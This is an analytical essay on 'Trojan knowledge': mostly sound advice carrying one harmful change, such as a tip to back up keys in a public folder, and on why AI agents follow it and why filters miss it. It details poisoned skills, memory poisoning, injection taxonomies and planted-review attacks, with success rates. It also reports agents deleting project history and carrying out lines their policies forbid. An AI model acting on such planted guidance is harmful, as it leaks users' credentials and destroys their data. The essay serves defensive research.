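# Trojan knowledge: mostly sound advice with one harmful change, why AI agents miss it, and how it might be detected

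## What Trojan knowledge is and how agents come to act on it

Trojan knowledge is advice that is mostly correct but contains a small change that harms whoever follows it. The name comes from computer security, where a Trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one or bundled with it. People have always had to deal with bad advice mixed in with good, but AI agents make the problem more pressing because they can read advice and act on it without a person watching. These agents are language models that read outside content and use tools on a user's behalf, for instance to send email, change files or run commands.

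In an invented example, a post on a public forum gives ten recommendations for looking after an agent's passwords and keys. A key here is a long string of characters that a program presents to an online service to show that it may use an account, and anyone with a copy can use the account too. Nine of the recommendations are sound, such as keeping keys out of program code, giving each key the narrowest permissions that will do the job, and replacing keys on a schedule. The tenth is to keep a backup copy in a particular place, so that a lost key never stops the agent's work, but other people can read what is stored there.

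Keeping a backup is reasonable and only the location is wrong, but that undoes most of the benefit of the other advice. Even replacing keys regularly stops helping, because each new key is also saved to the backup.

### From the forum to the agent's actions

A language model works on a single stretch of text, its context. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's context as the system instructions, tool descriptions, injected guidance and conversation history joined end to end. Retrieval adds outside material. The agent runs a search or opens a page, and the software around the model copies the text into the context. Suppose a user has asked her agent to sort out how it stores her keys. The agent searches for guidance, the post ranks well, and its ten recommendations are copied into the same context as her request. The user may never see them, and she can't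 count on the model to keep them apart from her request, because models often fail to separate information from instructions, as Liu and colleagues note from earlier research.

The agent might write the backup at once, and it might also make a note. Many agents have a memory, meaning notes they keep and reread in later sessions, and a long post could be shortened there to a line or two on how to handle keys. The note can easily omit the forum's name and the author. Microsoft (2026) uses the term "memory poisoning" for cases where an outsider gets unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, and warns that the assistant then treats them as the user's own legitimate preferences. Three weeks later, the user connects a new service. The agent consults its notes and puts the new key in the public backup, and anyone who investigates will find that it followed its own notes.

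The possible harm depends on what the agent can access. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that an attacker who compromises an agent may inherit whatever permissions it already had, including access to inboxes, calendars, files and connected services. With the ten recommendations, the attacker doesn't have to take control of the agent, because he can read the backup and log in himself.

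Agents do pick up advice from strangers in this way, and since January 2026 they have had a forum for it. Moltbook is a Reddit-style site where agents post, comment and vote while their owners watch. Meta has since bought it, as Reuters reported in *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). It is unclear how many of the posters are really agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person using a script, according to Fortune (2026). It makes little difference to an agent reading the advice whether an agent or a person wrote it. Moltbook's own prompt, quoted by the security company Knostic, suggests that agents "ask for advice on a tricky problem", and a built-in timer makes each agent re-read posts every 30 minutes, as The Decoder reported. A post about looking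 after keys would not stand out on the site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) grouped 4,943 of the most discussed posts by topic, and found that the largest group was about memory and context and the third largest was about malicious skills and whether to trust shared code.

Trojan knowledge can also reach an agent through a skill, a shared document of instructions that the agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task. Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model access to its user's computer. OpenClaw's users can install skills from a public marketplace, and some of these skills add guidance files to the agent's context before the user has typed anything. Liu and colleagues counted 134 popular skills that hook into the agent's operation in this general way, and the highest-rated of them had 221,000 downloads. These figures indicate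 how widely guidance can spread through skills, but they don't measure how much of it is harmful.

Liu and colleagues wrote harmful guidance to see what it could do. One of their skills describes the stored history of a software project as disposable clutter that people commonly remove. When the user later asks the agent to free some disk space, the agent deletes the history, and the record of past changes is permanently lost. Neither the user nor the skill told the agent to delete the history, but the skill falsely described it as safe to remove. Liu and colleagues offer two reasons why this works. Text that comes early in the context has a disproportionate influence on a model's output, and when a request is vague, the model fills the gaps with patterns from the context.

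The paper's abstract gives success rates from 16.0% to 64.2% across six models, while its introduction, which refers to a larger set of prompts, gives a maximum of 89%. In both cases, the guidance arrived through a channel that OpenClaw treats as trusted. A forum post is less trusted, at least until the agent copies it into its memory.

### Commands and false statements

Most work on protecting agents from what they read has been about planted commands. In prompt injection an attacker crafts text so that a model treats it as instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker leaves the instructions in content that the model reads while doing something else, such as a web page or an email. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that the attacker does not need instructions at all and can mislead an agent with biased, incomplete or false information. He sorts attacks by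 whether the attacker addresses the model directly or leaves text for it to find, and by whether the text works as instructions or as data. His table, with the examples paraphrased, looks like this:

| | Direct: the attacker writes to the model | Indirect: the attacker leaves text for the model to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character with no rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin to a stranger |
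| **Malicious data** | Persuasive adversarial prompts: a user wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother | Attacks by content: a web page offers free flights for life in return for a payment |

The post about keys belongs in the lower right-hand cell because its author never writes to the agent and the harm comes from a false claim about where a backup is safe.

Schlichtkrull explains the difference between the rows with two messages that an agent might find while shopping for airline tickets. Both begin by offering tickets for £100 on the writer's own website. In the first, the writer then tells the reader to ignore his competitors, even if they are cheaper. In the second, he promises to refund 90% of the price after three days.

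The first message contains a command that conflicts with the user's goal of getting a cheap ticket, so an agent that keeps to its task has grounds to disregard it. The second makes a promise and contains no command. If the promise is true, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should buy it. If the seller is lying, the agent does exactly what its user asked but pays £100 for a ticket it had good reason to think was a bargain. The wording is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the wording whether the seller is lying. Schlichtkrull proposes that the agent check such claims against outside evidence.

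The tenth recommendation does not fit this pair neatly. Advice is usually written in the imperative, and "keep a backup copy" directs the reader as much as "ignore my competitors" does. But the nine sound recommendations are imperatives too. An injection detector is a classifier that screens text for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If it flagged every imperative, it would reject the whole post and most instruction manuals. The author could also easily replace the harmful instruction with a false statement that does the same damage, such as that well-run agents keep their backups in a particular place.

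It seems better to distinguish planted commands from bad advice by how they influence the agent. A planted command works when the agent puts a stranger's order ahead of its user's wishes, while bad advice works because the agent is trying to fulfil those wishes. The user wants her keys safe, the author implies that the advice will keep them safe, and so the agent follows it. By this test, the tenth recommendation is false data phrased as an imperative.

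The test is not always usable in practice. An agent that relied on the implied claim and an agent that merely obeyed an imperative sentence both write the backup, and an observer may be unable to tell which happened. Skill files make the distinction harder still, because users install a skill so that the agent will follow its directions. A harmful direction in a skill file is therefore both false guidance and an instruction with some real claim to authority, so it fits both rows of the table.

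### Hidden text, backdoors and honest mistakes

All ten recommendations in the post about keys are visible to human readers. In a better-known kind of attack, someone puts text where software will read it and people will not, such as in a page's underlying code or in a colour that matches the background. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of such threats, calls this class "content injection". A defender can look for hidden text by comparing what a page displays with what the agent receives. That comparison finds nothing in the post about keys, because a human moderator and the agent read the same ten lines.

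Hidden text can enter an agent's memory by the same route as Trojan knowledge, so the two are easy to confuse. ITPro describes a demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint involving a travel assistant that remembers booking instructions between sessions. The assistant opens a page that looks like an ordinary emergency advisory but contains extra text that only the AI system sees. The demonstration would be a case of Trojan knowledge if the text were visible and included one bad booking tip among several good ones.

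In machine learning, the word "Trojan" more often refers to a fault in the model itself. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 review, covers attacks in which someone tampers with a network so that it misbehaves when a particular trigger appears in its input. The agent in the key example runs on an ordinary model that nobody has tampered with, and the post would still be on the forum if the owner switched to another model. The attacker needs only a forum account, not access to anyone's training process.

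Honest error is much harder to separate from Trojan knowledge, and the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Whoever wrote the tenth recommendation may once have lost a key, suffered for it, and never thought about who else can open the folder he uses. If so, he would write the same sentence as a thief. Schlichtkrull distinguishes four levels of intent behind false content: material not designed to fool anyone, such as rumours; satire; disinformation; and "botbait", which is disinformation made specifically for AI agents. His example of botbait is a trend of posting fake listings on online marketplaces with a warning to human shoppers to stay away. Unusually, whoever posts such a listing states its purpose on the page, at least for human readers, whereas a thief who writes security advice has no reason to do so.

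Intent still matters in some ways, because a thief will watch the backup location and rewrite the post if defenders learn to catch it, while a careless author will do neither. But the harm to the agent's owner is the same once anyone finds the copy. Defenders therefore have to judge whether the advice is safe, since the text may show no sign of ill will. For the same reason, anyone who counts Trojan knowledge on the open web by reading posts will also count some honest mistakes.

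### The names in use

There is no settled name for this kind of attack. Schlichtkrull's "attack by content" is the broadest candidate and includes scams, propaganda and fake charities, which may contain no sound advice. Liu and colleagues use "guidance injection" for harm framed as routine good practice. That is very close to the tenth recommendation, but they apply the term to the files an agent loads at start-up, not to what it might read on a forum.

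The "semantic manipulation" class in *AI Agent Traps* covers content that corrupts an agent's reasoning without overt commands. Much of this content works through slant more than falsehood. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* describes an agent that is choosing a supplier and becomes more likely to recommend one company if the search results keep praising it and raising doubts about its rivals. In that example the slant runs through everything the agent reads, whereas Trojan knowledge depends on a small change to material that is otherwise good. In a simulated test reported in beSpacific's *How to poison AI research agents*, adding as few as 13 words to a page was enough to make research agents recommend products that do not exist. *AI Agent Traps* puts the poisoning of an agent's memory in a separate class, "cognitive state traps", so the single post about keys would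 fall under both classes.

*The Trojan Knowledge*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the phrase "Trojan knowledge" for something else.

These differences in scope limit how far results can be compared. A success rate for guidance in a trusted start-up file does not carry over to guidance in a stranger's forum post, and a test with fake charities is weak evidence about how agents handle a list of nine good recommendations and one bad one.

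## Why one harmful line among sound ones is hard to flag

At least seven things make it hard for a forum to screen out the post about keys before any agent reads it, or for a developer to build a filter into the agent that does the same. Experiments have shown some of them, while others rest on argument or arithmetic. They don't all affect the same kinds of filter.

### No suspicious wording to match

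The simplest filters look for wording that doesn't belong. An instruction to send bitcoin stands out in a recipe because recipes don't normally mention sending money. The post about keys has no such wording. Its tenth recommendation is a sentence about keeping a backup, which a legitimate guide might well include.

If ten lines of advice are all imperatives and one is harmful, an injection detector has no more basis for flagging that one than the other nine. Schlichtkrull also argues that such a detector can't catch false information that comes without a command.

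In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful lines into skill files and tested agents on them. They point out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a defender must judge whether any are harmful rather than just detect that instructions are present. One inserted line, which closely resembles the tenth recommendation, follows some design tips in a skill for making slide presentations. It directs the agent to back up every document it edits to a "central server", which belongs to the attacker.

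Both arguments depend on how the defences work, and they seem sound for filters that match wording or look for commands. A forum could add a rule that flags any sentence mentioning both keys and backups. It would catch this post, but it would also flag many honest guides, and the author could avoid it by writing "spare copy" instead of "backup".

### True and false sentences read alike

A filter might look for signs of falsehood instead of signs of a command. People who lie in writing sometimes reveal it through their choice of words, and stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has had some success in detecting human-written misinformation. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, asked whether stylometry still works when a language model helps write or edit the text.

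In one experiment, Schuster and colleagues reversed a few statements in each of a set of New York Times articles. To keep the number of negations the same, they deleted "not" or "no" in some places and used a language model to find plausible places to add them elsewhere. They then trained Grover, a leading detector of machine-written news at the time, on examples of altered and unaltered articles. With two changes per article, Grover classified 53% of the articles correctly, which they describe as complete failure. With ten changes, it reached only 65%.

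In another experiment, a language model answered questions about CNN articles, and Grover distinguished the false answers from the true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Length may explain some of that accuracy, because false answers tended to be longer and a simple classifier using only length reached 56%. On answers of ten words or fewer, Grover's accuracy fell to 62%.

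The first experiment closely resembles what happens in the post about keys. Deleting "Do not" from the good advice "Do not keep the backup in a shared folder" turns it into something like the tenth recommendation. The vocabulary and tone hardly change, so a detector that looks at style has almost no evidence of the change.

The experiments therefore demonstrate this cause only for detectors from 2019 that judged how a text was written. A current language model has been trained on a lot of text about shared folders and can reason about what a sentence recommends. The experiments don't suggest that it would fail in the same way, only that it would have to judge the content instead of relying on the style.

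### One line in twenty

Even if a detector reacts to the tenth recommendation, the rest of the post may drown out the reaction. Say the post has 20 sentences and the detector gives each one a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Nineteen sentences score 0.02 and the bad one scores 0.60. The average for the post is

(19 × 0.02 + 0.60) ÷ 20 = 0.049.

A harmless post in which every sentence scored 0.05 would have a slightly higher average than the post with the harmful line. A detector that judges whole posts by their average will therefore let the harmful post through unless its threshold is low enough to stop many clean posts too. The author can also lower the average by adding more good advice. In a post of 100 sentences with the same harmful line, the average is about 0.026.

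These numbers are invented, and real detectors combine evidence in more complicated ways than averaging. But Schuster and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave Grover the different task of recognising machine-written text. Without further training, it caught 98% of articles that a model had written from start to finish. It caught 20% when about a fifth of the article was machine-written, and 1% when the share was about one hundredth, or a single sentence. (The complete articles came from a larger model than the partial ones, so dilution may not explain the whole drop.)

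After training on examples of the mixed articles, though, Grover detected 95% of those with a single machine-written sentence. A detector can therefore find one odd sentence in a long article if it has been trained on similar examples and the sentence differs from its surroundings in some regular way. The tenth recommendation may not differ from the other nine, because one person could have written all ten in the same sitting and in the same style.

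A detector could instead score each sentence separately and flag the post if any sentence crosses the threshold. This would catch the bad line, at 0.60, but any clean sentence could also set off a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 2% per sentence, a clean post of 20 sentences has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of passing, so the detector would flag about 33% of such posts. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.26% per sentence, and a threshold that strict might miss the bad line.

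The 33% figure assumes that errors on different sentences are independent, which they probably aren't. One writer's unusual phrasing may cause several false alarms in the same post, so the same number of false alarms would fall on fewer posts. The share of clean posts flagged would then be lower than 33%, though it can't fall below 2%.

Judging each sentence in isolation can also miss harm that comes from combining them. A more careful attacker might recommend the team folder for backups and, six sentences later, suggest giving visitors access to that folder to read the project notes. Either suggestion could be good advice on its own, but following both would give visitors access to the backups.

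### The same line can be right or wrong

Whether the tenth recommendation is harmful depends on facts that may not be in the post. Keeping a backup of the keys in the folder may be sensible for a company of three people if only they can open it, but is disastrous if the folder is open to the public. The harm also depends on what the keys unlock and whether the owner already has a rule about where copies may go.

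Schmotz and colleagues tested this dependence by writing 41 "contextual" lines, including the one about the central server, that could be legitimate or harmful depending on what the agent's owner allows. They ran each line under three conditions. In the first, the agent got no guidance. In the second, its system instructions included a policy that authorised the action, for instance by approving backups to the central server. In the third, the policy prohibited the action, for instance by forbidding file transfers to unapproved destinations. An agent that understood its setting would carry out the line when the policy authorised it and refuse when the policy prohibited it.

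The agents only partly adjusted to the policies they were given. Averaged over three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini), they carried out the inserted line in 46.8% of trials with no policy, 43.1% when a policy in their instructions authorised it, and 26.1% when one forbade it. Although authorisation did not raise the average, it often raised the rate for other developers' models, but tended not to for Claude models.

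Schmotz and colleagues also used language models to judge whether a skill was safe to recommend. The judges recommended between 88% and 99% of the unaltered skills and rejected most of the altered ones. Most judges still rejected the altered skills when given a policy that explicitly authorised the inserted line, though the Gemini models and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were exceptions. A judge that rejects a line whether or not it is authorised is reacting to something about the line without determining whether it is harmful in that setting.

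Measurements therefore show that models of early 2026 often handled the setting badly, at least for skill files. Extending this result to forum posts is a further inference, and it suggests that where a filter runs may matter as much as how good it is. A forum's filter checks a post once on behalf of every agent that might later see it, and it has no information about who has access to which folders, though the agent can often check. The filter would have to reject advice that is right for some readers or admit advice that is ruinous for others.

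### What the sound lines may do for the bad one

Nine good recommendations might also make a harmful tenth more believable. A reader who sees that the first few are correct may conclude that the author knows the subject and stop checking. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from research on how people deceive one another.

In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who considered themselves good at lying reported embedding their lies in truthful information. They were also more likely than poor liars to give details that nobody can verify. A poster who says he once lost a key and a week's work with it would be giving such a detail.

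Lies also seem harder to tell from the truth when they are embedded among true statements. *Cues to deception*, an experiment with Italian speakers, compared true accounts with outright lies and with lies embedded in otherwise true accounts. The outright lies differed more from the true accounts than the embedded lies did. Only one of the four verbal measures, the number of complications, was related to truthfulness. Complications are details that make a story more involved than it needs to be, and truth-tellers mentioned more of them than people who told outright lies. However, according to other research, a lie may have much the same verbal qualities whether the story around it is true or invented. In that case, the true material would make the lie harder to find without improving the lie itself.

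Deception doesn't require a false statement. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied "paltering", their term for using true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth most if used for commercial development, which was what the buyers planned. When sellers asked about these plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied and said the development would be residential, and some paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only developed residential property before.

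Among sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed afterwards that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The difference between the palter and lie groups was not statistically significant. Misled sellers would also accept much less for the land, about $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie, compared with $53.6 million after the truth. The three groups trusted the buyer about equally until the researchers revealed his real plan.

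One of the co-authors is Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers have been publicly disputed. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where this paper's data came from, includes answers from the other four. Three said she was not involved in collecting data for the land experiment, and the fourth didn't know.

The experiment suggests a version of the tenth recommendation that would be harder to detect. The author could write that many teams keep a backup of their keys in the shared folder and that a lost key has never stopped their work. Both claims might be true, in which case a filter that checked each sentence for falsehoods would find none, but the agent might still conclude that the shared folder is a good place for keys.

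It is a reasonable guess that sound advice makes an agent more likely to accept the bad advice next to it, but none of these studies tests this. Schmotz and colleagues did find that the position of a harmful line within a skill file affected their results more than the task the user had set. But position could matter for reasons unrelated to the sound advice, such as how much attention a model gives to different parts of a long file. A direct test would show agents the tenth recommendation alone and then with the other nine, and compare how often they followed it.

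### Honest advice is uneven too

Honest security guides don't always agree with one another or stay up to date. This makes it less reliable to filter out harmful advice by flagging recommendations that differ from what most guides advise.

Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 1,264 documents and extracted 374 distinct recommendations for ordinary users. They had 41 security professionals rate the recommendations, with three raters for each. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective. They had much more trouble deciding which mattered most, and between them placed 118 different recommendations among the top five things a user should do.

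Some of the advice the raters approved is hard to combine. For example, all three endorsed using a password manager, which is a program that remembers passwords, and a majority also endorsed not letting computers or browsers remember passwords. The two may be compatible, but a filter that compared one guide with another could easily flag them as contradictory.

All three raters disagreed with the current standard on when to change passwords. For years, guides told people to change them regularly. By the time of the study, the US standards agency NIST had dropped that advice and recommended changing a password only if there was reason to think it had been exposed. The raters judged it harmful to wait until a password was compromised, and their median estimate was that waiting would raise a user's risk by 30%.

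A filter trained on common opinion would therefore have flagged a post that followed NIST. It might well have passed the tenth recommendation, since making backups is among the most familiar advice and the post differs from the usual advice only in where to keep them. Disagreement with common advice can be a sign of error, newer knowledge, or an ordinary difference of opinion.

Redmiles and colleagues suggest that experts struggle to rank advice because they can rarely show that any of it is useless. Without measurements of how often people who follow a recommendation come to harm, almost all advice looks slightly helpful. This would also be a problem for anyone training a filter, because the labels for good and bad advice would probably come from similar experts.

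The unevenness of the advice is well documented, though the documents date from 2017, the ratings date from 2019, and the advice was for people. It is an inference that this unevenness leaves filters with a weak signal. The inference may be stronger for agents, since advice on how an agent should store its keys is newer and a standard has had less time to settle.

### Few bad posts, many false alarms

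The difficulties so far concern a single post. Another arises when a filter has to read many posts, nearly all of them harmless.

Suppose 1 post in 1,000 contains Trojan knowledge, and a detector catches 80% of those posts while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad posts** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Clean posts** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
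| **All posts** | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged posts, or about 1.6%, are bad. A moderator who checked them all would see about 62 false alarms for each bad post, and would probably start dismissing flags without reading carefully, including flags on a few of the 80 bad posts.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 post in 10 were bad, about 64% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If bad posts stayed at 1 in 1,000 but the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 44% would be correct. If the detector still caught 80% of bad posts but flagged about 33% of clean ones, as the sentence-by-sentence method above does, it would raise about 415 false alarms for each bad post it caught.

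The 5% is at least a realistic order of magnitude, since the judges that Schmotz and colleagues tested declined to recommend between 1% and 12% of unaltered skills. With 1 bad item in 1,000 and the same 80% catch rate, that range would mean roughly 12 to 150 false alarms per catch. But those judges saw only 23 different skills and were not reading forum posts.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the results for a real forum depend on how common bad posts are there. The detector is still useful, because the share of bad posts among those it doesn't flag drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged posts. Deleting 4,995 harmless posts would ruin the forum, but asking an agent to take a second look before it acts on any of them might add very little work.

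### Would an expert see it at once?

A security professional might find this explanation overcomplicated. She would read the tenth recommendation, notice that other people can open the folder, and reject it within seconds. She would often be right, because if the post names a place that is well known to be public, the harm follows from general knowledge. She doesn't need to know anything about the user, and the style of the sentence and the quality of the other nine recommendations shouldn't affect her judgment.

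But she is probably reading with a particular question in mind. Someone who has just heard that one line in ten is harmful checks each line for harm, whereas someone who wants to sort out her keys before lunch looks for what to do next. Even a reader who knows what to look for can miss a harmful change. Schuster and colleagues gave human readers the articles with two altered statements and highlighted the negations to help them. The readers recognised 91% of the untouched articles but only 59% of the altered ones. Some of these misses were harmless, because the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of them. The readers were also not experts on the articles' subjects, so specialists might have done better.

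Expertise also goes out of date, as it had for the raters who disagreed with NIST, and it can't supply facts about a particular user's accounts. Looking things up helps with both problems. Schuster and colleagues asked one volunteer to pick out false answers from the text alone. The volunteer scored 0.68 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when false answers are missed or true ones are flagged. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. This is weak evidence because there was only one person in each condition, but the difference is in the expected direction.

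The objection therefore holds when the danger is visible from general knowledge and the expert is checking for it. It is much weaker when the post recommends "the sync folder", which might be private on one computer and public on another. The expert would then have to look at the folder's sharing settings to tell whether the advice was safe.

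## How much harder it is: overt and subtle attacks compared

A filter can miss the post about keys, and an agent can follow its advice, but neither failure guarantees the other. An agent whose owner already has a good place for backups may read the post and ignore its tenth recommendation. Another agent may say that a shared folder is risky and save the keys there anyway.

Researchers measure a detector's failures by its pass rate, the share of items it lets through as harmless, and an agent's failures by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does or recommends what the attacker wanted. Subtle content could score higher on either measure than an overt payload, whose wording shows its harmful purpose. So far, experiments have found a large difference between the two in what injection detectors catch, and a smaller, less consistent difference in what agents do.

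### Planted reviews and planted commands

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, made the most direct comparison. They gave agents a page of customer reviews and asked for a recommendation, such as a surf school or a taxi driver. They had planted some of the reviews to steer the agent towards LocalGems, a fictitious company. In the main attack, a reviewer reports a false hazard at a competing business, such as a lapsed certification, and recommends LocalGems instead. The review never addresses the model. The comparison attack placed commands to the model in the same part of the page, with wording adapted from earlier research on AI search engines.

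The test covered ten kinds of travel business, with 50 questions about each. A quarter of the reviews on each page came from the attacker, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent named LocalGems as its first or only choice. The study included six models but tested the planted commands on only four of them.

With no filter, the commands did slightly better, succeeding in 66.0% of trials compared with 60.4% for the false hazards. The order reversed once Zendel and colleagues took account of two injection detectors, ProtectAI's classifier and Lakera Guard:

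| Text on the page | Success, no filter | Pass rate, ProtectAI | Success behind ProtectAI | Pass rate, Lakera Guard | Success behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False hazard** | 60.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 78% | 47.1% |
| **Planted command** | 66.0% | 54% | 35.7% | 16% | 10.6% |
| **False complaint of misconduct** | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% |
| **Genuine reviews** | n/a | 100% | n/a | 92% | n/a |

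With the detectors in place, the false hazards therefore succeeded 1.7 and 4.4 times as often as the commands. Lakera Guard flagged 22% of the false hazards, but it also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews. Nobody had tuned either attack to evade the detectors, so an attacker who disguised the commands might narrow the gap.

Zendel and colleagues calculated the success rates with detectors in place and did not run an agent on filtered pages. They multiplied each unfiltered success rate by the share of planted items that passed the detector. For Lakera Guard, 66.0% × 16% gives about 10.6%. This method suits pages with one planted item, but these pages held several, and the detectors judge each item separately. If each page had eight planted commands, each with an independent 16% chance of passing, at least one would get through on about 75% of pages. If one command also worked as well as eight,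 the success rate with Lakera Guard would be about 50%. The real figure could be anywhere between 10.6% and 50%, since one command may be less persuasive than eight, and items with similar wording will tend to pass or fail together.

A stricter filter could discard any page that contained a flagged item. If the eight commands passed or failed independently, this would stop nearly all the attacks that used them, with either detector. With Lakera Guard, though, it would also discard about 86% of clean pages, if the 8% false alarm rate applied independently to each of 24 genuine reviews. ProtectAI's classifier flagged none of the genuine reviews, so it would avoid this problem, but it would still let every false hazard through. The detectors clearly catch commands more easily than false hazards, but how much more easily depends on how the filter is used.

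### What made the reviews work

LocalGems was the first choice in 0.7% of trials when nothing was planted. A planted review that praised it without criticising anyone raised this to 6.8%, and one that accused its competitors of unethical conduct raised it to 8.2%. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. A false hazard was much more effective than either, so negative reviews in general don't explain the result.

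Agents usually chose LocalGems after ruling out its competitors as unsafe. In one example, a reviewer claimed that a tour guide abandoned a family during a medical emergency. The agent noted that older reviews of the guide were overwhelmingly positive, but gave more weight to the recent reports and recommended LocalGems. Another language model classified the agents' answers, and a human checker agreed with it on 90% of the outcomes but only moderately on the reasoning. The evidence about the agents' reasons is therefore weaker than the evidence about their choices.

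The false hazards worked far more often on some models than on others, succeeding in 86.5% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 22.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for a single model also depended on the subject. When Zendel and colleagues later ran Haiku 4.5 on only jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, the false hazards succeeded in 52.7% of trials.

These reviews are subtle only in that they contain no commands. They describe an alarming hazard, which agents cited in 99.8% of answers in the later run, also used as the baseline for testing an instruction to seek corroboration. The tenth recommendation, by contrast, gives a reader no reason to stop.

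Another set of planted reviews was calmer and so somewhat closer to Trojan knowledge. These reviews compared LocalGems with its competitors on ordinary qualities such as price and the guide's knowledge. They succeeded in at least 73% of trials on five of the six models, and did better than the false hazards on four. Haiku 4.5 was again the exception, at 9.3%. Planted reviews can therefore mislead an agent without warning of danger, though the attacker still wrote these reviews in full rather than adding one bad line to sound advice.

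### A few reviews among many

An attacker may need to control only a small part of the page. Zendel and colleagues expanded the jeep-tour page to 120 reviews and varied how many were planted. The attack succeeded in 74% of trials with four planted reviews and 78% with 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. Placing the planted reviews in the middle or at the bottom of the page, rather than at the top, lowered the success rate by at most 9.8 points, and fake upvotes had little effect.

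This test is more direct evidence about dilution than the arithmetic of averaged suspicion scores, but it covers only one kind of business and two models, with 50 answers for each number of reviews. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose LocalGems almost every time, which left little room for a difference to show. Grok 4.3 chose it 52% of the time with four reviews, 40% with 16 and 64% with 32. The test also diluted planted reviews with other people's reviews, whereas all ten recommendations in the post about keys come from one author, so the agent may judge them together.

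The attack also worked on finished products. Zendel and colleagues put a page of reviews on a website they controlled and asked four AI browsers for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack:

| Browser agent | False hazard | Planted command |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft Edge with Copilot** | 100% | 20% |
| **Perplexity's Comet** | 60% | 0% |
| **OpenAI's Codex browser** | 20% | 0% |
| **Brave's assistant** | 100% | 100% |

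Even with 20 trials each, the differences for Edge and Comet are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The Codex difference, four successes against none, could be. All the trials used a single page, and the companies' instructions and filters may have contributed to the results, so the experiment can't show why the browsers differed.

In the tests described so far, the agent received the planted text directly. When an agent has to search, the search must first return that text. Zendel and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using false hazards about taxi drivers and jeep tours. The attack succeeded in 98% of trials when the agent received the page directly. The success rate fell to 30–57% with keyword search, depending on how many pages it returned, and to 1–31% with a search that matched meaning. A search must also return a planted forum post before the post's wording can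 affect the agent.

### Obvious and contextual lines in skill files

Skill files allow a comparison closer to the post about keys, because the harmful line sits among sound instructions. Schmotz and colleagues tested 30 "obvious" lines along with their 41 contextual ones, such as the backup to a "central server". An agent should never carry out an obvious line, whatever its owner's policies, because doing so would cause harm such as destroying the user's files.

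It is easy to compare the wrong figures here. The chart at the front of the paper shows contextual lines beside obvious ones, but its contextual results come from trials in which the agent's instructions included a policy against the action. The obvious lines had no such policies. The fairer comparison is with contextual lines that also had none:

| Model | Obvious lines | Contextual lines, no policy | Contextual lines, action forbidden |
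|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 56.1% | 67.9% | 47.4% |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini** | 75.3% | 70.3% | 54.3% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 36.6% | 46.4% | 33.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 61.0% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 41.5% | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 35.8% | 40.6% | 42.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73.8% | 79.1% | 66.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 58.0% | 63.5% | 54.0% |
| **Average of the eight** | 54.8% | 58.9% | 48.1% |

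Without a policy, six of the eight models followed contextual lines more often than obvious ones. With a policy that forbade the action, only Haiku 4.5 did. Subtle attacks therefore look more successful than obvious ones in the middle column but less successful in the last.

Even in the fairer comparison, the average difference is only about 4 points. In another of the paper's comparisons, limited to lines written out in full in the skill file, the success rates are almost identical, at 53.8% for contextual lines and 53.7% for obvious ones. A contextual success also isn't always clearly a mistake by the agent. An agent that backs up a file to a "central server" when nobody has told it not to may be doing what its owner would want.

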